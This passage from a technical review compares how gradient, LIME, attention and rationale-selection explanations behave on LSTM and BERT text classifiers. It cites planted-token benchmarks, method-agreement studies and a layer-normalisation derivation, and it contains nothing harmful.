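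Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM. On BERT, it scored only 0.29 on the sentences, 0.59 on the full reviews and 0.41 on the comments. The gradient norm scored between 0.87 and 1.00 in all nine BERT tests but only 0.50 to 0.56 on the LSTM's two-token shortcuts. A value near 0.5 suggests that it usually found only one of the two tokens. On the full reviews with an ordered pair, a reader would have to go through 50 tokens on average to find both.

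Both models had learned the shortcuts almost perfectly, so the differences between their explanations do not reflect the cues they used. A researcher who applied gradient times input to both models would still conclude that the LSTM relied on the planted tokens far more than BERT did, and with the gradient norm would often conclude the opposite.

In BERT, the precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For the ordered pair in film-review sentences, it was 0.71 with the mask baseline, 0.31 with zeros and 0.14 with the padding vector. In these tests, integrated gradients did no better than the gradient norm with any of the three baselines, although LIT's *Components and Features*, the documentation of a Google tool for inspecting models, calls the method "more robust" than the two simpler gradient methods.

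LIME performed most similarly on the two models, so it is the safest of the four methods for comparing them. Even so, it scored 0.85 for the LSTM and 0.59 for BERT on toxic comments with a token in context. For BERT, unknown-word tokens mostly worked better than mask tokens. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because only unknown-word tokens appeared during fine-tuning.

These results come from a single training run of each model, so there is no baseline for how much the explanations vary between random seeds. The LSTM also had an attention layer on top, and the two models differed in the other ways that usually come with a change from GloVe to BERT.

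### Why multiplying by the vector might fail

Bastings and colleagues suggest that the gradient norm works better on BERT because the model's residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, give the gradient a more direct path. They did not test this. It also doesn't explain why gradient times input does worse on BERT than the gradient norm, since both methods use the same gradient. If the gradient's length identifies the planted token 99% of the time, the errors must come from multiplying the gradient by the word's vector.

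Gradient times input ranked the single planted token first in 29% of film-review sentences, but the token's mean rank was 17, so its average rank in the other 71% must have been about (17 − 0.29)/0.71 ≈ 23.5. These sentences average about 20 tokens, or slightly more after BERT's tokenizer splits them. So when the method missed the planted token, it usually ranked the token near the bottom, which means that it gave the token a large score with the wrong sign. The same calculation gives an average rank of about 257 on the full reviews, again near the end of the list. Ranking tokens by absolute score would probably have found many more of the planted tokens.

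Layer normalisation offers another possible cause, one that Bastings and colleagues do not discuss. It subtracts the mean of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation. *Layer Normalization* (2016) points out that rescaling an input therefore leaves the output unchanged. Suppose that f depends on a vector x only through its normalised version. Then, for any positive number c,

f(cx) = f(x).

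Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

x·∇f(x) = 0.

The gradient is at right angles to the word's vector, so gradient times input is zero however important the word is. The function f(x) = x₁/‖x‖ is a simpler example with the same property. At x = (3, 4), its gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so gradient times input is 3 × 0.128 − 4 × 0.096 = 0. The gradient norm is 0.16, which is nonzero because f still depends on x.

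Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived a more exact version of this result. Real implementations add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Leaving aside the layer's learned scale and shift, they showed that

score before normalisation = ε/(ε + variance) × score after normalisation.

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about 1/100,000 of the score remains. To fix this, they treat the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient, so that the score passes through the layer.

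To compare the two versions, Ali and colleagues replaced every word in a text with an unknown-word token, then restored the words in order of their scores and tracked the probability of the correct class. On film-review sentences, the area under the probability curve was 0.664 for a random order, 0.847 for ordinary gradient times input and 0.907 with the constant divisor. The constant divisor improved results on all nine datasets, which also included images and molecules. But ordinary gradient times input still did far better than a random order on the sentences, so it does not always fail on transformers.

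### Which vector did the study use?

BERT normalises the sum of its token, position and passage vectors before the first transformer layer. Bastings and colleagues call xᵢ the embedding of the input token, which could mean the token's row in the table, the sum, or the normalised sum. The argument has different consequences for each:

| Vector used as xᵢ | What gradient times input should give |
|---|---|
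| the sum | almost exactly zero |
| the token's row alone | minus the combined score of the position and passage vectors |
| the normalised sum | no fixed value, since this normalisation has already happened |

The second row follows because all three added vectors have the same gradient, and that gradient is at right angles to their sum.

Some results suggest the sum. In all nine BERT tests, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had the same precision as gradient times input. This would be expected if the model ignores a vector's scale, because the gradient would then change in length but not direction along the line from zero to x, and averaging it would leave the ranking unchanged. On the LSTM, the two methods often differed, with precision of 0.67 against 0.35 on the full reviews with a token in context.

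Another sign comes from a variant that averages the components of the gradient. Because layer normalisation subtracts the mean, adding the same constant to every component of x has no effect, so the gradient's components must add up to zero and their average should be little more than rounding error. Bastings and colleagues computed this average from both the score f and the probability σ(f). Switching between them multiplies all the gradients in a text by the same positive number, which cannot change the true order of the averages. Precision on the LSTM did not change, but on BERT it changed slightly, for example from 0.38 to 0.34, as would be expected if the scores were tiny and their order depended on rounding.

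Other results fit this explanation less well. If gradient times input were also mostly rounding error, the same switch should have changed its precision on BERT, but it did not. Random signs would put a planted token first about half the time, but the method did so in 29% of the sentences. Layer normalisation is therefore a plausible but unproven cause. Computing the scores from each of the three vectors in the same trained model would test this directly.

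This detail matters in practice because software often hides it. In LIT, the user's own model code supplies the embeddings and gradients, so two people can apply "gradient times input" to the same BERT classifier but take the gradient at different points. *Interpreto* (2025), a library for explaining transformers, by default multiplies gradients by the input. The problem also affects newer models. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduces a simpler version of layer normalization, now common in large language models, that doesn't subtract the mean but whose output still doesn't depend on the input vector's scale.

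### Texts with missing words

Methods such as LIME avoid gradients, but they test the classifier on unnatural texts. BERT mixes information across tokens, so deleting "never" can change every upper-layer vector, including the one at the classification token.

In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) measured this effect on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. They removed either a random sentence from each passage or the same number of words chosen at random. They then compared BERT's classification-token vectors with those of the original passages, using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to match the other. The distance was 4.1 after removing sentences and 8.6 after removing scattered words. Even when they removed only five words, a simple classifier could tell the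 altered passages from the originals more easily than when they removed a whole sentence. The same was true of RoBERTa and two other transformers.

LIME therefore fits its linear model partly to BERT's outputs on broken text. Rychener and colleagues propose removing whole sentences instead of individual words. On a benchmark where one sentence is known to contain the answer to a question, their method scored 88.6 out of 100 for identifying that sentence with ten altered copies of the text. LIME scored 37.7 with ten copies and 58.0 with a hundred. However, removing whole sentences gives a coarser explanation, which could not separate the effect of "never" from that of "dull".

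They tested no static embeddings, and an LSTM on GloVe vectors might also handle missing words badly. LIME's near-perfect scores on single planted tokens suggest that removing words does little harm when one token decides the label. It may do more harm when the evidence is weak or spread over many words.

### Preferences for certain positions and tokens

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, studied an extreme case of weak evidence: text with no information about the label. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of commas and full stops, and assigned the labels at random. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on these data with ten seeds each, then recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first in each of 1,000 test sequences.

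With no preference, each position should come first equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from this pattern with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They measured preferences for particular tokens in the same way. For sequences of varied punctuation marks, the averages over the six methods were:

| | BERT | ModernBERT |
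|---|---|---|
| Preference for positions | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Preference for tokens | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT thus had less position bias and more token bias. Average position bias was also lower in ModernBERT for sequences of nouns, determiners and full stops, but the two models were equal on commas and full stops. The plain gradient usually had the strongest position bias. On commas and full stops, it reached 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the start of the sequence. LIME's corresponding values were 0.23 and 0.07.

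BERT's position vectors may be one reason for such preferences. BERT adds a position vector to each word's vector, so f has the same gradient with respect to both. A large gradient at the first token may therefore mean that the model is sensitive to the word, to its position or to both. GloVe vectors contain no position information, and ModernBERT introduces it later, by rotating vectors inside the attention layers. Position vectors cannot be the whole explanation, since the plain gradient was even more biased in ModernBERT on one of the datasets.

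Kamp and colleagues argue that the bias comes from the methods rather than the models, because the models had nothing to learn. But the output of a classifier trained on random labels may still depend on the first token, in which case a faithful method should rank that token first. The disagreement between methods on the same model is better evidence for their claim, because the methods cannot all be right.

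They also tested the methods on recognising causal sentences, a task that both models learned almost perfectly. Each input combined three sentences of the same class in all six possible orders, so an unbiased method should pick each sentence position equally often. For BERT, the methods slightly favoured the last sentence, especially when none of the sentences was causal. A clear cue in the text seems to reduce position bias, which would help explain why the gradient norm did so well on planted tokens. The comparison is loose, however, because Kamp and colleagues do not specify how they turned each plain gradient into a single number, a choice that greatly affected the results of Bastings and colleagues.

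### Do explanations survive small edits?

A reader might also expect an explanation to stay the same when someone corrects a typing error. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and four much larger decoder models, which process text from left to right and can generate it. They removed each word in turn and used the fall in the probability of the predicted label as that word's score:

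sᵢ = P(label | full text) − P(label | text without word i).

For BERT and RoBERTa, the probability came from a classification layer. Zhang and colleagues instructed the decoder models to classify the text and used the probability that each possible label word would be the next token.

The researchers edited 200 texts from each of three datasets in six ways, at three levels of severity: swapping letters, deleting letters, replacing words, deleting words, reordering words, and translating the text into German and back. The flip rate, the share of cases in which the highest-scoring word changed, averaged 0.470 for BERT and RoBERTa and 0.125 for the decoder models. The largest decoder model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, had a flip rate of 0.083. The gap between BERT and RoBERTa and the decoder models remained when the researchers counted only cases in which the label stayed the same.

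Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that size could explain the difference, since the decoder models had at least 56 times as many parameters. Their formula, as described, also compares the top word's position before and after an edit, not the word itself. If "dull" is the top word of "The bank heist is never dull" and an edit deletes "the", "dull" moves from sixth to fifth place, which counts as a flip. This could inflate the rate of 0.834 for BERT and RoBERTa after word deletions.

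The decoder models' rate after deletions was only 0.198. In a film review of 200 words, deleting even 5% of them would almost always change the position of a top word in the middle of the text. Either the program compared words rather than positions, or the decoder models' top words tended to be near the beginning. Ties could explain the second possibility, because Zhang and colleagues resolve them in favour of the leftmost word. If a model is so confident that removing any one word leaves its reported probability unchanged, the first word ranks top both before and after the edit, and the explanation is stable only because it does not distinguish between words. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often ties occurred.

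They also do not report fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa or how accurate the models were. RoBERTa's label consistency was 1.000 on every dataset, even though some edits deleted a fifth of the words. A classifier that gives every text the same label would also have perfect consistency, and its word scores could be little more than noise. Without accuracy figures, the flip rates are weak evidence that trained BERT classifiers have unstable explanations. The study also included no static embeddings for comparison.

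### Explanations that use a separate embedding

Some explanations use word vectors that play no part in the classifier. In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Swedish BERT to tell apart speeches by the two largest parties in the Swedish parliament. The model was right 78% of the time, while two human annotators scored 58% and 56% on a sample of 100 speeches. To describe what distinguished the parties, Saynova and colleagues ran LIME on the correctly classified speeches in a separate set of 2,000 and collected the ten most important words from each speech. Dropping words found in only one or two speeches left 1,456 words for the Moderates and 1,334 for the Social Democrats.

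They sorted these lists in two ways. The first divides a word's total LIME score by the number of times it occurs, which lowers the rank of common words that seldom matter. The second looks up each word in a separate table of pretrained static vectors. It then uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the listed words' vectors vary most, and sorts the words by their position along it. The first words for the Moderates, in translation, were:

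| Rank | Sorted by LIME score | Sorted by static vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left-wing government | expenditure area |
| 2 | poverty alleviation | the budget bill |
| 3 | benefits dependency | employment tax credit |

Both lists come from the same classifier and the same LIME explanations. The second ordering doesn't reflect how much each word affected BERT's predictions, because LIME is used only to select the words on the list. "The budget bill" ranked second for the Moderates and first for the Social Democrats, so it does little to distinguish the two parties. Saynova and colleagues wanted to separate political terms from everyday words, and the static vectors do this reasonably well.

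The same procedure could mislead someone comparing a GloVe classifier with BERT. If LIME selected the same words for both models, the static vectors would put those words in the same order, even if one model relied mainly on "left-wing government" and the other on "the budget bill".

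## Attention weights as explanations

Many LSTM classifiers seem to have a built-in explanation in their attention weights. These classifiers use the weights to average the hidden states at all positions, then pass the result to the output layer. Showing the weights as a heatmap requires no gradients or altered texts. What the heatmap shows about individual words depends on how much context each hidden state contains.

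### One weight for each hidden state

Let hᵢ be the state of a bidirectional LSTM at word i. The attention layer computes a score eᵢ for each state and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

eᵢ = v·tanh(Whᵢ), αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ).

Training sets the vector v and the matrix W. If θ is the weight vector of the output layer, the classifier's score, apart from a constant, is

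f = α₁(θ·h₁) + α₂(θ·h₂) + … + αₙ(θ·hₙ).

The attention-weighted sum is exact, but it adds up hidden states, and each state can contain information from other words. In the heist review, even the state at "the" can depend on "never" and "dull". A weight of 0.6 at "dull" means that 60% of the average comes from the vector at that position, whichever words that vector's information came from.

Each state's contribution to the score is its weight times θ·hᵢ, so a state with θ·hᵢ = 0 adds nothing, however high its weight. If the LSTM has carried the same evidence to every position, so that θ·hᵢ is always 2, then f is 2 for any weights, and the heatmap could highlight any word.

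### Removing the context

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared a bidirectional LSTM with a much simpler encoder that only projects each word's vector, hᵢ = ReLU(Pxᵢ), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each of its states depends on a single word. Both encoders started from the same pretrained word vectors and had the same kind of attention layer. For each text, Jain and Wallace computed Kendall's tau between the attention weights and the absolute values of gradient times input. The table gives the mean for each of the two classes:

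| Task | Word vectors | LSTM | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | fastText | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Full film reviews | fastText | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | fastText | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| World or business news | GloVe | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | trained on medical notes | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 |

The word vectors were the same at the start, so the gap comes from the encoder. Using a static embedding therefore does not guarantee that attention weights describe words. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) found the same contrast between the two encoders on medical text.

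Part of the gap between the projection model and the LSTM follows from the formulas. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. In the projection model, word i then affects the score only through the term αᵢ(θ·hᵢ), so its gradient score contains αᵢ as a factor. In the LSTM, the word affects every state, and αᵢ is only one of n weights in its gradient score. Deleting words instead of taking gradients gave a similar gap, but removing word i from the projection model lowers f by αᵢ(θ·hᵢ − f)/(1 − αᵢ), which also grows with αᵢ. The high correlations therefore reflect how a word's attention weight scales its effect when there is no context, and they are not independent evidence for attention as an explanation.

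*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that attention trained directly over word embeddings without an encoder picks out the tokens defined in the paper as completely positive or completely negative.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained LSTMs but not their hidden states. For one negative film review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave practically the same output, and shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either is misleading. Such alternative weights were common, but were harder to find for patients whom the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in those patients' notes are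 strong evidence. This would be expected from the formula for f, because the weights hardly matter when θ·hᵢ is similar at most positions.

### Moving the weights to another network

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object that Jain and Wallace chose new attention weights separately for each text, without using the layer that normally computes them, so no trained model had produced those weights. They also argue that an explanation is not wrong just because another one exists.

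They therefore trained complete LSTMs to imitate the original model's predictions while attending to different positions. On full film reviews, one of these adversarial models had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, even though its attention was very different. So Jain and Wallace were right that alternative attention weights exist, at least for some datasets.

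Wiegreffe and Pinter next tested whether the weights would help a network that processes each word separately. They fixed this network's attention weights in advance and trained the rest of it, with these F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.812 | 0.863 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.817 | 0.888 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
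| Original LSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.592 | 0.700 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The simpler network performed better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. It did worse with the adversarial weights than with equal weights on both film datasets, although the LSTM that produced the adversarial weights classified full reviews as well as the original. This is probably because an LSTM can carry the evidence from "never dull" to whichever position it attends to, while the simpler network has only the word at that position, such as "the". Two heatmaps for the same prediction can therefore differ greatly in what they reveal about words, which is the main answer to Jain and Wallace.

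However, the test does not establish that the weights are faithful. The LSTM processed the whole text before computing its weights, so it could have inferred the label from one part of a review and then given high weights to words elsewhere that fit that label. Those weights would help another network without showing what determined the LSTM's own prediction. The gain on film-review sentences was also small.

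A simpler check is to make all the attention weights in the LSTM equal. On the two news and newsgroup tasks this lowered F1 by less than 0.01, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks because the models did not need attention. One of them is the baseball and hockey task, where Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations.

### Combining BERT's layers

An LSTM classifier usually has one attention mechanism, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out. The base version of BERT has twelve attention heads in each of its twelve layers. If each word of the heist review is one token, the review has eight tokens, including the classification token and a separator at the end. Each head then computes 64 weights, and the whole model computes 9,216.

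Averaging the classification token's weights over the heads of the last layer gives a single score per token. But because of token mixing, those weights do not belong to single tokens. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), BERT's deeper layers also consistently put a significant share of their attention on the classification and separator tokens, which have no content.

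Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, traces the weights back to the input. Let Wₗ be the matrix of attention weights in layer l, averaged over its heads. To account for the residual connections, rollout mixes Wₗ equally with the identity matrix I and multiplies the results:

R = A_L … A₂A₁, where Aₗ = ½(Wₗ + I).

The row of R for the classification token gives the explanation. Suppose a two-layer model's input is the classification token, "never" and "dull". In the first layer, "dull" gives 0.8 of its attention to "never" and 0.2 to itself, while the classification token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the classification token attends only to "dull", so the last layer's weights are 0 for "never" and 1 for "dull". Rollout instead gives "never" ½ × ½ × 0.8 = 0.2, "dull" ½ × (½ + ½ × 0.2) = 0.3, and the classification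 token the remaining 0.5.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural. In the last layer, the rank correlation with gradient scores was 0.46 for raw attention and 0.54 for rollout. When they instead measured importance by replacing each word with an unknown-word token, the correlations were 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on film-review sentences, the correlations with gradients were only 0.09 and 0.13, so rollout's success in the small model did not carry over to a pretrained text classifier.

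Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, list what the method leaves out: the matrices that transform vectors before and after attention averages them, layer normalisation, and the feed-forward layers. They also examine what repeated averaging does to R. Half the largest total difference between any two of its rows,

κ = ½ maxᵢₖ Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − Rₖⱼ|,

is zero when all rows are identical. In their transformers, which predicted people's age from metabolic measurements, κ fell with depth. If the same happens in a text classifier, the classification token's row will be nearly the same as that of any other token, and rollout will say little about what the classification token in particular draws on.

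Neither kind of attention score depends on the label. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) ranked tokens separately for different classes and found rank correlations close to 1 between classes for raw attention and rollout. This is expected because the model computes its attention weights before the output layer compares the classes. The heatmap for the heist review would therefore be the same whether it was used to explain a positive or a negative label. Unsigned gradient norms share this limitation in a classifier with a single score f, because f and −f have gradients of the same length.

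Recent work has tried to make better use of the weights. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) uses them to define the quantity that Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, divide among the tokens. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network that uses the attention weights in BERT's last layer to predict which words people would highlight. The network's F1 score for matching human highlights in film-review sentences was 0.398, compared with 0.327 for raw attention, 0.258 for random selection and 0.133 for rollout. On a task about grammatical errors, all twelve existing methods in the comparison scored below random selection. These scores measure plausibility: attention evidently contains information that helps predict what people would highlight, but Mihaila's training objective does not measure whether BERT relied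 on those words.

Attention scores also vary between nearly identical models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared ten variants of DistilBERT, made by adding small random changes to its weights, and ranked tokens by the attention they received across all heads and layers. The average rank correlation between variants was 0.64. Random noise is a poor substitute for retraining, though, and the paper reports far fewer reversals in the order of neighbouring tokens after fine-tuning.

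In newer language models that process text from left to right, attention often gathers on the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) suggests that this limits mixing between the other tokens. Removing the special start token from the input of a model that had always been trained with it raised the model's loss from 2.69 to 7.56. So a token can receive a lot of attention and be essential to the computation without being evidence for any particular answer.

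### Agreement between methods on one model

Jain and Wallace treated attention's weak correlation with gradients as evidence against attention. That argument requires some reason to trust the gradients. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) examined how well other attribution methods agree with one another. They trained a bidirectional LSTM on fastText vectors and fine-tuned DistilBERT, with three seeds each, on two film-review datasets and three datasets of sentence pairs. For 500 test texts per model, they computed Kendall's tau between the methods' complete token rankings. Their methods included DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline text. They also included Grad-SHAP, which approximates SHAP using integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which approximates it using DeepLIFT. For attention scores, they used raw weights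 for the LSTM and rollout for DistilBERT.

| Methods compared | Film sentences, LSTM | Film sentences, DistilBERT | Full reviews, LSTM | Full reviews, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
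| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Agreement was also lower on DistilBERT than on the LSTM for most sentence-pair comparisons. For example, on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, LIME and integrated gradients had a tau of 0.33 on the LSTM and 0.18 on DistilBERT. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives averages that leave out pairs of closely related methods. In these averages, agreement among the non-attention methods fell from 0.43 on the LSTM to 0.11 on DistilBERT, while their agreement with attention hardly changed (0.18 and 0.17).

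Jain and Wallace's criticism therefore has some force for the LSTM, where attention is the outlier, but very little for DistilBERT, where the methods used as standards disagree with one another as much as they disagree with attention. Even on the LSTM, equal attention weights gave almost the same accuracy on both film datasets, so the learned weights may have contributed little to the predictions.

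The comparison changes the embedding, the encoder and the pretraining together, and the methods' settings may matter too. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline. In planted-word tests on BERT by Bastings and colleagues, integrated gradients was far less precise with that baseline than with the mask token. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods is informative only when they share such choices, because otherwise they compute different quantities. The low agreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP is harder to dismiss, since both are meant to approximate SHAP values.

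Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging explanation methods by how well they agree with each other. If established methods disagree, none of them can serve as the standard. Several different rankings of the words may also be faithful to the model, because a ranking captures only a small part of the model's behaviour. Methods can also highlight the same word and still have a low Kendall's tau. For one film-review sentence, almost every method highlighted "technically", yet the average correlation was 0.01.

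High agreement between explanation methods does not prove much either, because related methods can make the same mistake. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline apparently did so on BERT in the planted-word tests. Neely and colleagues recommend that people check whether explanations match their intuition, but this tests plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Keeping hidden states close to their words

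Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, changed how much the hidden states resemble their own words while keeping the type of model the same. They trained a bidirectional LSTM on GloVe vectors and fine-tuned DistilBERT, each with and without an extra penalty. One penalty, called tying, is the average squared distance between a hidden state and the word vector at the same position:

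(1/n) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The other, conicity, is the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean state of the text, so reducing it pushes the states apart. Jukić and colleagues then measured agreement among DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and their two SHAP variants. The average Pearson correlations over five seeds were:

| Task | LSTM, no penalty | LSTM, conicity | LSTM, tying | DistilBERT, no penalty | DistilBERT, conicity | DistilBERT, tying |
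|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Type of question | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Full film reviews | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Tying raised agreement in every case, while conicity had mixed effects. F1 fell by at most 0.03. Within each architecture, the results support the idea that context in the hidden states makes methods disagree. But the penalty produces a different classifier, whose explanations do not show which words the original relied on. The penalty may also push the classifier towards adding up separate word contributions, in which case these methods should give nearly the same scores.

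Jukić and colleagues prefer Pearson's correlation to Kendall's tau because it uses the sizes of the scores. In their example, two methods give "great" by far the highest score in a seven-word sentence but rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders. Tau is −0.43, while Pearson's correlation is 0.99. But with Pearson's correlation, one very large score can hide disagreement about all the other words. The choice of measure cannot explain the gap between the architectures, since Neely and colleagues obtained similar results with both.

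Agreement also depended on how easily a model learned a text. The average correlation was 0.24 for film-review sentences that the models without a penalty classified correctly after all five rounds of training, and 0.36 for those they classified correctly after only two or three. Jukić and colleagues suggest that easy texts contain so much evidence for the label that small changes hardly affect the output, leaving gradient-based methods little to measure. If more texts are easy for BERT than for a GloVe model, BERT's explanations could agree less for that reason alone. A fair comparison would therefore match the texts by how confidently each model classifies them.

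## Classifiers that select their own rationales

Attribution and attention methods score words that the classifier has already read, so a word with a low score may still have influenced the label. Classifiers that select a rationale avoid this uncertainty by discarding the rest of the text before they predict a label. The words selected with BERT have often matched human highlights much less closely than those selected with a GRU, even though BERT is the stronger encoder.

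### A generator and a predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. The generator reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. A random draw then sets zₜ to 1 if word t stays and to 0 if it goes. The predictor receives only the words that stay and outputs the label. Training uses no human highlights. It minimises the average, over random draws, of

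cost = prediction error + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|.

The first sum counts the selected words, so λ₁ controls the rationale's length. The second counts switches between selected and unselected words, so λ₂ favours unbroken phrases. In "The bank heist is never dull", selecting "never dull" gives two words and one switch, while selecting "heist" and "dull" gives two words and three switches. For beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ = 2λ₁, which would make the penalties in this example 4λ₁ and 8λ₁.

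A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible selections, too many to average over, so Lei and colleagues sampled a few. They multiplied each selection's loss by the gradient of its log-probability and used the mean of these products to update the generator. Most later studies replace the random draw with a smooth approximation, so that ordinary gradients can pass from the predictor to the generator. They also replace the first penalty with λ₁ |share selected − s|, which pushes the selected share of the text towards a chosen value s.

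The predictor receives only the words the generator selects, so the rationale is faithful by construction in the sense that the predictor cannot use any other words, whichever embedding the classifier uses. But the generator receives the whole text, and its selection can itself reveal the label. If it keeps a dash in negative reviews and drops it from positive ones, the predictor only has to check for a dash. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a GRU model. The reviewer complains of "stale cereal grains", but the rationale is a single "-", and the predicted label is correct. The predictor used only the dash, which does not explain how the generator recognised the review as negative.

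### Scoring rationales against human highlights

The usual test data come from BeerAdvocate, a website whose users rate a beer's appearance, aroma and palate (how it feels in the mouth) separately. For about 1,000 reviews, annotators marked which sentences concern which aspect. Lei and colleagues measured precision, the share of selected words that lie in the sentences marked for that aspect. Their model's precision was 96% for appearance, 95% for aroma and 80% for palate, compared with 81%, 88% and 65% for the highest-weighted words of an attention model.

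Later studies mostly report F1. If R is the set of highlighted words and S the set of selected words,

precision = |R ∩ S| / |S|, recall = |R ∩ S| / |R|,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If readers highlight "is never dull" and the generator selects "never dull", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. If the generator selects "heist" instead, F1 is 0, even though the predictor based its label on that word. F1 therefore measures plausibility, not faithfulness. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point.

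### From a GRU to BERT

*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders on the aroma task. The table shows F1 (out of 100) for Lei and colleagues' basic method, for the method in *FR*, in which the generator and predictor share one encoder, and for a method that adds a module to guide the selection.

| Encoder | Basic method | Shared encoder | Guided selection |
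|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, one layer | 41.8 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| GRU, three layers | 44.9 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| BERT | 32.0 | 39.5 | 38.4 |

Adding GRU layers helped, but BERT did worse than a single GRU layer with every method. Yuan and colleagues do not name the word vectors their GRUs used. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer comparison with GloVe. On the appearance task, the basic method scored 72.3 with a GRU on GloVe vectors and 14.7 with BERT. The shared-encoder method scored 82.8 with the GRU and 29.8 with BERT.

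Chen and colleagues had already obtained low F1 scores when they used one BERT as the generator and another as the predictor. They tested two methods, one that draws its selections at random during training and one that computes them deterministically under a length limit. According to a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues, the first method's F1 scores were 20.5 for beer appearance and 23.5 for hotel cleanliness, and the second's were 28.6 and 19.5. The two methods still classified the beer reviews with 93.8% and 95.4% accuracy, at least as high as the 93.8% of a BERT that read the full text.

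Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether selecting a rationale protects a classifier from misleading text. They added sentences such as "The tea looks horrible" to beer reviews with the opposite label. The accuracy of the full-text BERT fell to 59.5%, while the two rationale models kept 88.0% and 89.7%. Models with implausible rationales can still leave out irrelevant text well. On hotel reviews, however, the rationale models fell to 59.3% and 51.3%, and the full-text model fell only to 79.3%. When the added sentence described a car as "dirty" or "clean", the first model's generator selected that adjective 98.5% of the time.

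### Why one method has many scores

Published scores for the same method can differ by 20 points or more without any change of encoder. These are F1 scores for the basic method with a GRU on the aroma task, from the 2022 and 2023 papers by Liu and colleagues:

| Reviews | Share of words selected | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| original collection | 10% | 37.6 |
| original collection | 20% | 43.5 |
| original collection | 30% | 36.4 |
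| subset with less correlated ratings | 15.1% | 58.1 |

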